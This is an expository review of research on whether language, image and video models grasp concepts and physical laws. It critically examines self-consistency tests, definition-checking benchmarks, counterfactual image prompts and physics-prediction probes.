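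In their own experiment, Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios about everyday cause and effect, each with a choice of two endings. People chose the better ending 71% of the time, and irrelevant details changed their answers. When coffee was on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the item was stew, fewer than 1% gave that answer.

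Lapses of attention do not fully explain the errors. A second group of 70 people saw some of the scenarios twice, and their accuracy correlated at 0.60 between the two occasions. Many models made similar mistakes on the same scenarios, although DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%.

Some of the wrong answers may be sensible readings of a strange story. If a story mentions a stew and then a stove, readers naturally assume that the stove is heating the stew, despite what the first sentence said about a table. The scenarios also test knowledge of events rather than the application of definitions, so they are only indirect evidence about how models handle haiku or dominant strategies.

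Still, the results count against a strict version of the premise. People's errors were predictable, but they varied with the object in the sentence and did not follow from one mistaken rule. A weaker version could still be true, namely that people who can define a concept apply it correctly often enough for exams to be useful. To say that models are worse at this, researchers would have to measure how often people fail on the same tasks.

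### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model may fail to use a definition because it consistently misinterprets it, or because it applies different standards in different tasks. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether each item it had written was an example.

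They again doubled the rate of disagreement so that guessing would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. No single interpretation f can describe a model that offers a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one. In these cases, the formal definition of potemkin understanding does not quite fit the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Three of the nine were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored 0.16 (o1-mini), 0.04 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.03 (o3-mini). Of the three, only DeepSeek-R1 was in the main experiment, where it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It was therefore almost perfectly self-consistent on freely chosen examples but often failed to produce or repair an example on request.

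A second automatic test gave a different result, with no general advantage for reasoning models. Each model wrote and answered new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly. It then graded its own answers, along with versions to which it had deliberately added a small mistake. The rescaled rate of disagreement was 0.62 overall, 0.66 for both o1-mini and o3-mini, and 0.50 for DeepSeek-R1.

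The researchers describe this rate as a lower bound on potemkins because it does not count wrong answers that the model approves. The rate also does not show which step went wrong. In one example, the mistake was in the grading. Claude correctly said that two people are third cousins if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers, but then disagreed with this statement when grading it.

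In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied this kind of agreement in ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They took questions from five benchmarks and had each model name the concept a question relied on, which gave 491 concepts and 3,951 scored trials across 12 tests.

One test is similar to the method described in this report. The model generates a short text that is clearly an example of the concept but "not a standard textbook or canonical one". In a separate query, the same model classifies the text as a valid example or not. In a parallel test, the model generates an invalid example and then classifies it as invalid or not.

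The models accepted 94% of their own valid examples and recognised 83% of their own invalid ones as invalid. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, these figures are 0.89 and 0.67. Some models differed greatly from these averages, especially on invalid examples. Mistral Large recognised only 28% of its own invalid examples, which is worse than guessing.

Part of this agreement may come from a tendency to say yes. In both tests, and in the eight others that end with a yes-or-no question, the consistent answer is always "yes", so a model that always gave this answer would score perfectly on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated such a bias from real consistency. The 2025 test was better in this respect, because the right answer was "yes" for examples and "no" for non-examples.

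A mistake in a prompt may have lowered another score. On a test where the model lists instances of a concept, the score was 0.60, the lowest of the six tests that involve examples and properties. The prompt gives a tulip as an instance of a flower, but its first illustration lists "rose, sunflower, daisy" as instances of "tulip". A model that followed this illustration would list the wrong kind of thing and might well reject the list later.

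### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose a model has learned that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. It will write poems with that pattern and classify all of them as haiku, so its agreement will be perfect but its validity rate will be zero.

More generally, let v be the share of a model's examples that are valid, s the chance that it accepts a valid one, and r the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The share of its own examples that it accepts is

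v·s + (1 − v)·r.

If the model is a perfect judge (s = 1, r = 0), an acceptance rate of 94% means that 94% of its examples are valid. But if it accepts 88% of invalid examples as well as all valid ones, the same acceptance rate means that only half are valid. Telling these cases apart requires checking the examples independently, but the method's main attraction is that it avoids such checks. The test also did not check whether the examples differed from those in textbooks.

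Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with 215 medical mistakes that clinicians had validated. In one case, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model called the symptoms very consistent with anxiety and recommended emergency care only if certain warning signs occurred, but the clinicians wanted urgent safety instructions.

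Across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, greater consistency was associated with repeating more of these mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. Each 0.1 increase in the consistency score corresponded to about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036).

This link holds only between models. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). The evidence is in effect a comparison of at most ten models, which differ in many other ways. For example, a model inclined to agree might approve its own work and go along with a patient's theory about anxiety. The study gives no reason to think that making a particular model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

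The result also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, in which a model must give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and later classify the explanation as complete or incomplete. Models correctly labelled it incomplete only 46% of the time. Without this test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same model as well as the same concept.

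### Definitions with a phrase missing

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) also tests whether models recognise that something is missing. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an altered version of each. For 2,678 of them, a program removed a qualifying phrase. For the rest, it replaced important words with related but wrong ones. The researchers expected models to recognise the correct definitions and miss many of the changes, but mostly found the opposite.

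| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Rejected with a phrase removed | Rejected with words replaced | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning) | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% | 57% |
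| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% | 56% |

Opus 4.6 accepted about half of the definitions with a phrase removed. The other five models rejected nearly all of them, but also rejected most of the correct definitions. The last column therefore averages the share of correct definitions that a model accepted and the share of all altered definitions that it rejected. A model that rejected everything would score 50%. Opus 4.6 scored highest on this measure, despite missing the most changes.

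With reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted more of the correct definitions but still rejected two thirds of them. Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of these rejections and found that in 62% of them the model's criticism was accurate but its standard was too high. Most of the faults that the other models cited did not exist.

The design of the task may partly explain the results. The published prompt for judging whether a technical definition is correct has a space for the definition but no separate space for the term. If the models were not given the term, they had to guess what the text was supposed to define. Some of the altered definitions were also easy to reject without expertise. One began "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects", which is barely coherent English.

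But some of the removed phrases were hardly essential. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Without the quoted phrase, most readers would probably still assume the failure is in the part the spare replaces.

GPT-5.2 seems to have made that assumption. It accepted the shortened definition, but its explanation restored the missing phrase by describing the spare as taking over when the primary element fails. Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, a way of moving data into a computer's main memory only when a program needs it. The altered definition no longer mentioned main memory as the destination, but Opus included it when explaining why it accepted the definition.

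Both models could evidently produce the qualification, so their accepting a definition without it is poor evidence that they had not learned it. They may simply have read the definition charitably, as a person might. A better test would be a case that meets the shortened definition but not the full one. For instance, a tester could describe a spare pump that starts when an unrelated alarm fails and ask whether this is standby redundancy.

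## Image requests that separate the typical from the required

Cases like the spare pump can also test image models. A spider that has lost a leg is still a spider, so asking for one tests whether a model treats eight legs as typical of spiders or as required.

Researchers often group this request with requests for a cake eating a cat and water flowing uphill. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, puts six-fingered hands, mice hunting cats and reversals of cause and effect under the heading "counterfactual". *FineGRAIN* (2025), which catalogues the errors of image models, has one category for prompts that are "possible but unlikely or opposite of expected". All of these things are hard to draw because training pictures rarely show them, but a failure means something different in each case.

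### The spider, the cake and the stream

A spider with seven legs is unusual but still a spider. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking every new image generator for an art deco silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. Gemini drew all eight legs but acknowledged the mistake. ChatGPT Images 2.0 removed the wrong leg, and further requests produced a five-legged spider with a piece of the unwanted leg floating nearby. A more experienced user later got the right spider after a few attempts.

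Gemini's picture is what we would expect from a model that treats eight legs as part of being a spider. ChatGPT's first picture is evidence against that explanation in its case, because the spider had seven legs. ChatGPT had difficulty choosing which leg to remove, but "left" may be ambiguous in a silhouette, which doesn't show whether we are seeing the spider's back or belly. An eight-legged spider could also result from a problem with counting or with the word "missing". If a model can draw exactly seven pencils but never a seven-legged spider, its problem is specific to spiders.

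In a comment on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), Kenny Easwaran reported that ChatGPT and Gemini correctly drew a cake eating a cat, an unusual scene, while Midjourney drew a cat eating a cake. This mistake gives no reason to doubt that Midjourney can draw both cats and cakes. It reversed the relation between them, either because it didn't use the word order or because cats eat things and cakes don't. Asking for a horse following a cow, and then for a cow following a horse, would test word order alone, since neither scene is strange.

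A model may also fail at a combination even though it has learned the unusual attribute. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, worked with older Stable Diffusion models that struggle with requests such as "a hairy octopus". At each step of denoising, they obtain the model's noise estimate for that prompt, for plain "an octopus" and for no prompt at all (∅), and combine them:

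ε̃ = s·ε(hairy octopus) + (1 − s)·ε(∅) + r·[ε(hairy octopus) − ε(octopus)].

The first two terms are the standard way to make a picture follow its prompt. The last term amplifies whatever distinguishes a hairy octopus from an ordinary one, with strength r. This produces hairy octopuses without further training, so the original model must have had some usable information about what the word "hairy" should change. The method also supplies the outline of an ordinary octopus to preserve the body's shape, so the extra term is only partly responsible for the result.

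For a stream to flow uphill, a physical law would have to change. If a model draws the stream running downhill however we phrase the request, it may have learned that water runs downhill so thoroughly that a prompt cannot override it. Unlike the time on photographed clocks, this regularity is not an accident of how people take pictures. The failure could therefore be evidence that the model has grasped how water behaves. It is still a limitation, because people who know that water runs downhill can easily draw it running uphill, but the limitation is in drawing exceptions to a regularity.

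Success is also weak evidence. A model that had learned nothing about gravity might draw an uphill stream more readily than one that had learned about it. To learn more, the tester has to check that the model can draw the normal scene, and then check whether its image of the altered scene shows consequences of the changed law that the prompt does not describe.

### Rabbits and bicycles, 2022 to 2025

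Some requests for unusual instances and combinations have been tried for long enough to show how quickly the results change. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) gave OpenAI's image generator 14 deliberately difficult prompts. For five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was fully correct, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. That October, in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, Davis (2022) tried ten prompts about unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears.

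In November 2024, Davis gave ChatGPT-4o those ten prompts and seven that Gary Marcus had used in 2022 (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis 2024). When a picture was wrong, Davis explained the problem, and ChatGPT normally had three chances to get it right. He repeated the experiment in July 2025 and described it in a second report with the same title (Davis 2025). The table shows some of the results.

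| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Failed | Correct at once |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Failed | Correct at once |
| Rabbit with human ears | Failed | Correct on the second try |
| Aeroplane with eagle's wings | Failed | Failed |
| Bicycle with no wheels | Failed | Failed |
| Coffee cup with many holes | Failed | Failed |

In 2022, DALL-E 2 produced correct pictures for only one of the 17 prompts, a table with a glass top and wooden legs. Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don't Ride This Bike! Generative AI's persistent trouble with compositionality and parts*, called the 2024 results only slightly better and counted 13 failures. Davis's 2025 report gives the number of 2024 failures as 11, so some of the verdicts were evidently close. By July 2025, only four of those 11 failures remained.

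The text that accompanied the 2024 pictures was often better than the pictures. ChatGPT correctly wrote that without a bridge the strings would lie flat against the violin's body, but the picture beside this text still had the bridge. At that time, ChatGPT used a separate image generator, DALL-E 3. The language model could describe a violin without a bridge, so we should not take the pictures as evidence of what it had learned.

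The failures that remained in 2025 were of different kinds. The aeroplane had eagle's wings as well as its ordinary ones, which suggests that the model could add an unusual part more easily than remove a typical one. The bicycle's wheels were gone by the second try, but its chain was still wrong on the third. Another bicycle, meant to have orange pedals, failed because only one pedal was visible. Davis then asked for an ordinary bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed three times at that too. The pedals have to point in opposite directions because they share an axle, and the model had trouble with this coupling, as other models do with the hands of a clock.

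A typical feature can spoil an otherwise possible picture, as happened with the coffee cup. Davis pointed out in 2024 that he had never said the cup was full. An empty cup with holes would have been easy to draw in a physically plausible way, but ChatGPT kept adding coffee and then had to show it leaking, or not leaking, through the holes.

This record is small and informal, and the one person who judged the pictures also helped the system by explaining its mistakes. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no further repeat as of May 2026. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus describes a later version that drew and labelled a bicycle much better, though one spoke label pointed at nothing. When he asked for an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers, the system put the rear gear mechanism inside the back wheel. He concedes that the average person could not complete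 this task either.

Researchers now use image models to produce pictures of unusual animals for other tests. *HoloCount* (2026) had Gemini draw animals and objects with up to three parts too many or too few, and kept the pictures in which a person could clearly see the intended number. Gemini can therefore draw such things at least some of the time. Measuring how often would be laborious, because vision-language models have been unreliable at checking such pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, five models from 2025 correctly counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals only 2.12% of the time. A model with that accuracy would reject almost every picture in which the image model had drawn the intended number of legs.

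### Capitals with too much ornament

A category may also require a feature to be absent. The capital, or top, of a Doric column is plain, while a Corinthian capital has carved acanthus leaves. Adding the leaves to a Doric capital makes it more ornate, but it is no longer Doric.

In *Architecture inside the mirage*, Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026) asked five image generators for four pictures of each of 30 architectural styles and elements, or 600 pictures in all. Two architectural historians on the team scored each picture against criteria they had set in advance and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 42% of the pictures accurate overall, with rates for individual generators ranging from 32% for Microsoft Image Generator to 52% for Google's Imagen 3.

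Five generators each made four pictures of each type of capital, for a total of 20 per type. The historians accepted 95% of the Corinthian capitals but only 5% of the Doric and 5% of the Ionic. Many of the rejected Doric capitals had acanthus leaves and scrolls. A generator that drew a Corinthian capital whatever the request would have got much the same results, so the 95% is little evidence that these models captured what makes a capital Corinthian. We can see this only by comparing the Corinthian results with those for the plainer capitals.

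The same pattern appeared in other images. Byzantine buildings sometimes had convincing surface decoration but badly arranged volumes, and some buildings in the plain International Style had too many floors. The researchers think the International Style buildings were based on Le Corbusier's Villa Savoye, which has only two floors.

Models drew common styles more accurately than rare ones, averaging 2.05 correct pictures out of four compared with 0.76. The comparison includes only five rare prompts, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). The pictures date from January 2025, so current models may well have learned to draw a Doric column correctly.

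### CF-World: scenes under changed laws

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested image models on changed laws much more systematically. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food every time the farmer appears, until Thanksgiving. Their test, Counterfactual-World or CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each scenario has a prompt at three levels. An invented example about ice would look like this:

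1. Factual: a glass of water with ice cubes in it.
2. Changed law with the outcome stated: ice is denser than water, so the ice cubes in a glass of water lie on the bottom.
3. Changed law without the outcome: ice is denser than water, and there are ice cubes in a glass of water.

Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios from textbook principles. Five of the researchers reviewed them and kept the 36.4% that at least two reviewers approved. They rejected the others mainly because the outcome would be unclear in a picture or the reasoning was faulty. This filtering matters most at the third level, since a changed law can have more than one plausible consequence.

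A vision-language model scores each picture by answering questions of three kinds. Questions about basic image quality have a total weight of 1 to 3, the main feature that the scenario requires has 12 to 16, and the consistency of the rest of the scene has 7 to 9. Each answer is a score s between 0 and 1, and the picture's score is the weighted average

B = Σ w<sub>j</sub>s<sub>j</sub> / Σ w<sub>j</sub>.

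With weights of 2, 14 and 8, a sharp picture of ice floating as usual would score 2/24, or about 0.08, for a prompt with the changed law. A model's average score is therefore not a validity rate, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the pictures are perfect and half worthless, or that all of them are half right.

A counterfactual score counts only if the factual picture for the same scenario scores at least 0.5; otherwise it is set to zero. This is sensible, because a model that puts ice cubes on the bottom of the glass even in the normal scene has not shown that it can follow a changed law. The researchers chose the threshold by comparing scores with human verdicts on 150 pictures, where a cutoff of 0.5 matched those verdicts 94% of the time. The rule somewhat lowers the counterfactual averages of models that often fail the factual version, but too little to explain most of the drops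 below.

The table gives average scores from two judges, Qwen3-VL and then Gemini-3-Pro.

| Model | Factual | Outcome stated | Outcome not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

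All 14 models scored lower on the counterfactual prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best at all three levels. BAGEL was the weakest by Qwen's scores, and Janus-Pro was the weakest by Gemini's. Nobody seems to have published CF-World results for newer models such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.0, which appear in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), or for the GPT 2.5 models that drew every requested clock time.

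Lei and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is reasoning about rules, but the averages don't clearly support this. Under both judges, the larger drop in score came between the factual prompt and the prompt that states the outcome, except for GPT-Image-1.5 when Gemini was the judge. A model that has been told the ice lies on the bottom can draw that without reasoning about density. The picture need not break a physical law, since ice made from heavy water sinks in ordinary water. Making the rest of the scene consistent may still require some reasoning, but that consistency accounts for only about a third of the score.

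The step from the second level to the third better measures whether a model can work out a consequence. Averaged over five runs, a version of BAGEL that reasons in words before drawing scored 0.285 at the third level, compared with 0.172 for the ordinary version. So part of the difficulty was deducing what to draw.

The researchers also suggest that a strong grasp of the normal world can make counterfactual prompts harder for a model. Qwen-Image scored slightly higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts and clearly lower when the prompt stated the outcome. We would expect this pattern if a model could not suspend a regularity it had learned, but this compares only two models, and the four models with the highest factual scores also had the four highest counterfactual scores.

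### Symbols, rare pairs and missing nouns

Three further experiments on the ten openly available models were meant to explain the failures. The first replaced realistic scenes with simple symbols, so that drawing would be easy and only the rule would matter. It used 198 prompts for 33 rules, each in its normal form and several altered forms, such as gravity pulling to the left.

Scores were low for both the altered rules and the normal ones. Z-image, the best model, fell from 0.61 to 0.53, FLUX.2-dev fell from 0.53 to 0.52, and Qwen-Image stayed at 0.40. Lei and colleagues write that rule scores "collapse to 0.37" of their normal value, but only Janus-Pro fell that far, from 0.19 to 0.07. Every other model kept at least three quarters of its score. If the main difficulty were setting aside the real law of gravity, the models should have done well when gravity pointed down. Most of them seem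 to have had trouble applying any rule to symbols, as the researchers acknowledge.

The second experiment changed no laws and instead tested 113 pairs of things that seldom occur together, each matched with a common pair. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones, so they could evidently draw most of the rare combinations. We can't compare these scores directly with those from the first experiment, because the two used different items and scoring.

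In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the prompts that state the outcome, replacing the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions. In the invented example, "ice cubes" might become "small transparent blocks of frozen liquid". The idea is that models associate a noun with an object's usual appearance, but may not do so with a description. All ten models improved, which is unlikely to be luck, but the average gain was only about 0.04. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, while several others gained no more than their scores vary between runs. Descriptions also give the model more detail about what to draw, which may explain part of the gain. Rewriting the factual prompts in the same way would have tested that.

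### Who wrote the questions

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the scenarios, the required features and the scoring questions, and was also one of the two judges. The highest-scoring model, Nano Banana Pro, is from the same family and is also called Gemini-3-Pro-Image-Preview.

To check the judges, two members of the team that had reviewed the scenarios scored 1,000 pictures, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev, without knowing which model had made each one. The researchers sorted the scores into five bands and measured agreement with κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.85 between the two people, 0.76 between them and Qwen, and 0.71 between them and Gemini. Gemini's agreement with the two people was 0.84 on pictures from Nano Banana Pro, which belongs to the same model family, but 0.58 on those from FLUX.2-dev. Qwen's agreement with them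 was about the same for both models.

Nano Banana Pro also came first when Qwen was the judge, so its ranking did not depend on Gemini's verdicts alone. But with Qwen judging, its lead over GPT-Image-1.5 was only 0.01 when the outcome was stated. The human check doesn't show whether the questions were good, because people answered the same questions that Gemini had written.

### Attributes that nobody requested

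A model can do everything a prompt asks and still add the same extras every time. Kasaei and Rohban point out that checking only the requested elements misses these additions, such as a rider on every horse. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, measured such additions by keeping a person's occupation the same and changing the setting. They wrote prompts for 92 occupations, each with no setting, with a related place and activity, and with an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Four image models, none among the newest, produced 66,240 pictures from 1,656 prompts, and GPT-5-mini recorded up to 30 kinds of attribute in each picture.

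The setting changed the scene's composition and framing more than it changed the person. Dancers were female in 98–100% of pictures from every model, and carpenters were male in 97–100%. Bakers had an apron in about a third of the pictures, with little difference between settings.

The main statistic measures how concentrated the labels for an attribute are:

1 − H(p) / log k,

where H(p) is the entropy of the labels' frequencies and k is the number of possible labels. It is 0 if all the labels are equally common and 1 if only one ever occurs. With all occupations pooled, it rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one, and the abstract presents this as its central result. But when Kolli and colleagues calculated it for each occupation and then took the average, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings made different occupations look more like one another, without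 making the pictures of any one occupation more uniform on average.

A second score measures how well a label persists when the setting changes. It is the percentage of pictures with that label, divided by one plus the label's range across settings in percentage points. This penalises tiny differences severely. In the pictures from FLUX.1, dancers were female 98% of the time with a range of 4 points, which gives a score of 19.7. A label that appeared in only 20% of pictures, but equally often in each setting, would score slightly higher, so the underlying percentages are more informative.

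GPT-5-mini's judgments might have reflected typical features rather than what the pictures showed, but three people who examined 1,200 of the pictures largely agreed with them (κ = 0.82). It is less clear which persistent attributes are faults. Someone who draws a baker on a beach has to show that the person is a baker, and an apron does this, just as people give an invented animal legs and eyes to show that it is an animal. A dancer's sex, however, does not help identify her as a dancer.

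A feature can also persist in a model's pictures even when the model is able to change it, as Seedream 5 Pro's clocks showed. Kolli and colleagues named attributes in one set of prompts, such as "a photo of a male bartender", to check that GPT-5-mini would find them. But they chose attributes that already dominated the pictures of each occupation, so these prompts didn't test whether a model could depart from its habits. Requesting a male dancer and a female carpenter in each of the same settings would test this.

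## Physical laws in orbit and video models

Physical motion is easier to test than architectural style, because physical laws define the essential relation exactly and a program can measure whether an output obeys it. A historian can reject a capital as not Doric, but can't measure how Doric it is. The colour of a falling ball, the scale of the scene and the background are incidental to the motion, so a tester can change them freely.

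### Timing a fall

Without air resistance, an object dropped from height h lands after t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s² on Earth). A fall from 1.25 m takes about 0.5 seconds. If a ball in a generated video takes 0.7 seconds to fall the same distance, the formula gives g = 2h/t² = 2.5/0.49, or about 5.1 m/s², roughly half of Earth's gravity.

The ball may still be falling correctly. If the video plays at 72% of natural speed, an ordinary fall from 1.25 m lasts 0.7 seconds. At natural speed, the fall also lasts 0.7 seconds if the scene is larger than it looks and the drop is really 2.4 m. A generated video has no true scale or clock, so a single fall cannot rule out either explanation.

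Two falls in the same video are more informative than one. Fall time grows with the square root of height, so a fall from 5 m must take twice as long as a fall from 1.25 m, whatever the gravity, scale and playback speed. If the ball dropped from 1.25 m lands after 0.7 seconds, the ball dropped from 5 m should land after 1.4 seconds. If it lands after 1.1 seconds, no single correction to any of these can make both falls right.

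### A model that predicts orbits

Kepler's laws can predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. Their inductive bias probe tests how a trained model generalises from limited data on a new task. A model that has learned the law should rely on masses and distances in any new task that depends on them.

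1. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position.
2. They checked its predictions for new planetary systems, which were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999).
3. They fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on a new task, to output the force on a planet. It received the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor.
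4. They fine-tuned it again on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's predictions.

The correct formula is Newton's, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program analysed five samples of predictions and found a different formula for each, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass.

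For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the same force data to a very simple prediction method, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples.

The strange formulas may not be laws that the model uses. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and if its predictions follow no simple law, the search will probably return a different formula for each sample. The result is good evidence that the predictions followed no clear law, but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that the model constructs a different law for each sample.

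The comparison also favours the simple method, which received the planet's mass, m₂, directly. The transformer could not work out m₂ from the path, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The researchers partly compensated by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Two of their other results avoid the problem. In step 3 they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the masses from the task, and the model still did badly. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals both masses, and the program found F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

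A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests that such models may instead learn the information needed for the predictions they are trained to make. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

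### Whether fine-tuning brings out what a model has learned

A model might have learned a law and still fail the probe, because a small amount of fine-tuning may not be enough to connect what it has learned to a new kind of output. The simple method's success shows that the force data were sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities in a convenient form, but the transformer may have had them in a less convenient form.

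The researchers' own test of language models supports this objection. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, then asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can state Newton's law, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Failing such a test therefore shows that a model did not apply the law, but not whether it had learned it.

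The number of fine-tuning examples also affects the results. In the Othello experiment, one score measured how similarly a model treated different move sequences that led to the same board, and another measured how well it distinguished different boards. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's first score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its second rose from 0.36 to 0.85. It isn't obvious which number of examples is right for judging what the transformer had learned.

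Still, nine thousand planetary systems are not a tiny training set, and a law that a model cannot use after that much training is little use for new problems. The fairest conclusion is that this transformer learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a law of gravitation it could readily use.

### Collisions inside and outside the training range

In a similar experiment, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, trained video diffusion models from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved at constant speed, flew in an arc or collided. In a perfectly elastic collision, the total momentum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ and the total kinetic energy ½m₁v₁² + ½m₂v₂² are the same before and after. Each model received the first few frames and generated the rest, and a program compared the balls' velocities in the generated frames with the correct ones.

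The models were almost perfectly accurate on new videos in which the balls had sizes and speeds similar to those in training. When the balls were larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training, the errors were about ten times as large. Neither enlarging the models nor increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos solved this.

The models handled recombination much better. In this test, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. A model trained on 6 combinations produced physically abnormal videos for 67% of scenes with held-out combinations, compared with 10% for a model trained on 60. Zhao and colleagues had found something similar with their coloured circles, where the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of pictures.

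The mistakes suggest that the models were imitating the most similar training videos. One model was trained only on videos of fast balls, some moving left and others right. Given frames of a slow ball, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction in the frames it generated next. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its velocity should not make this mistake.

To find out which features determined similarity, Kang and colleagues trained the model on examples in which two features always occurred together, then tested it on examples that broke the pairing. For example, if each shape had its own colour in training, they tested the model with a shape in the other shape's colour. The model usually kept the colour and changed the shape. Across several comparisons, colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape.

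This order puts colour, which is irrelevant to how a ball moves, ahead of velocity, which is essential. The training videos did little to discourage this, because the tied features predicted the outcome equally well in them. But a video in which an object changes shape as it rolls is wrong on any account of motion. The models were fairly small and were trained only on simple simulations, so the results don't settle what a model might learn from millions of real videos.

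### Continuing real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests models trained on real footage. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 396 videos of 66 staged events involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives either one frame or up to three seconds of video and must generate the next five seconds. In one event, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck in the middle, so the dominoes beyond the duck should stay upright.

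A program compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how their pixels differ. A second real recording of the same event gets a combined score of 100. Google's VideoPoet, given several input frames, scored highest of eight model versions at 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest at 10.0.

These scores measure similarity to one recording and are calculated without using any law of physics. Sora lost points because it often cut to another camera angle despite instructions to keep the camera still. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are outdated as a ranking.

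Some individual mistakes are more revealing. In early trials, Google's Lumiere was given a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. In a test of Runway Gen 3, a burning match was moving into a glass of water. When the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it. The water should have put the flame out, but the model generated a typical use of a match instead.

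### Gravity in generated videos

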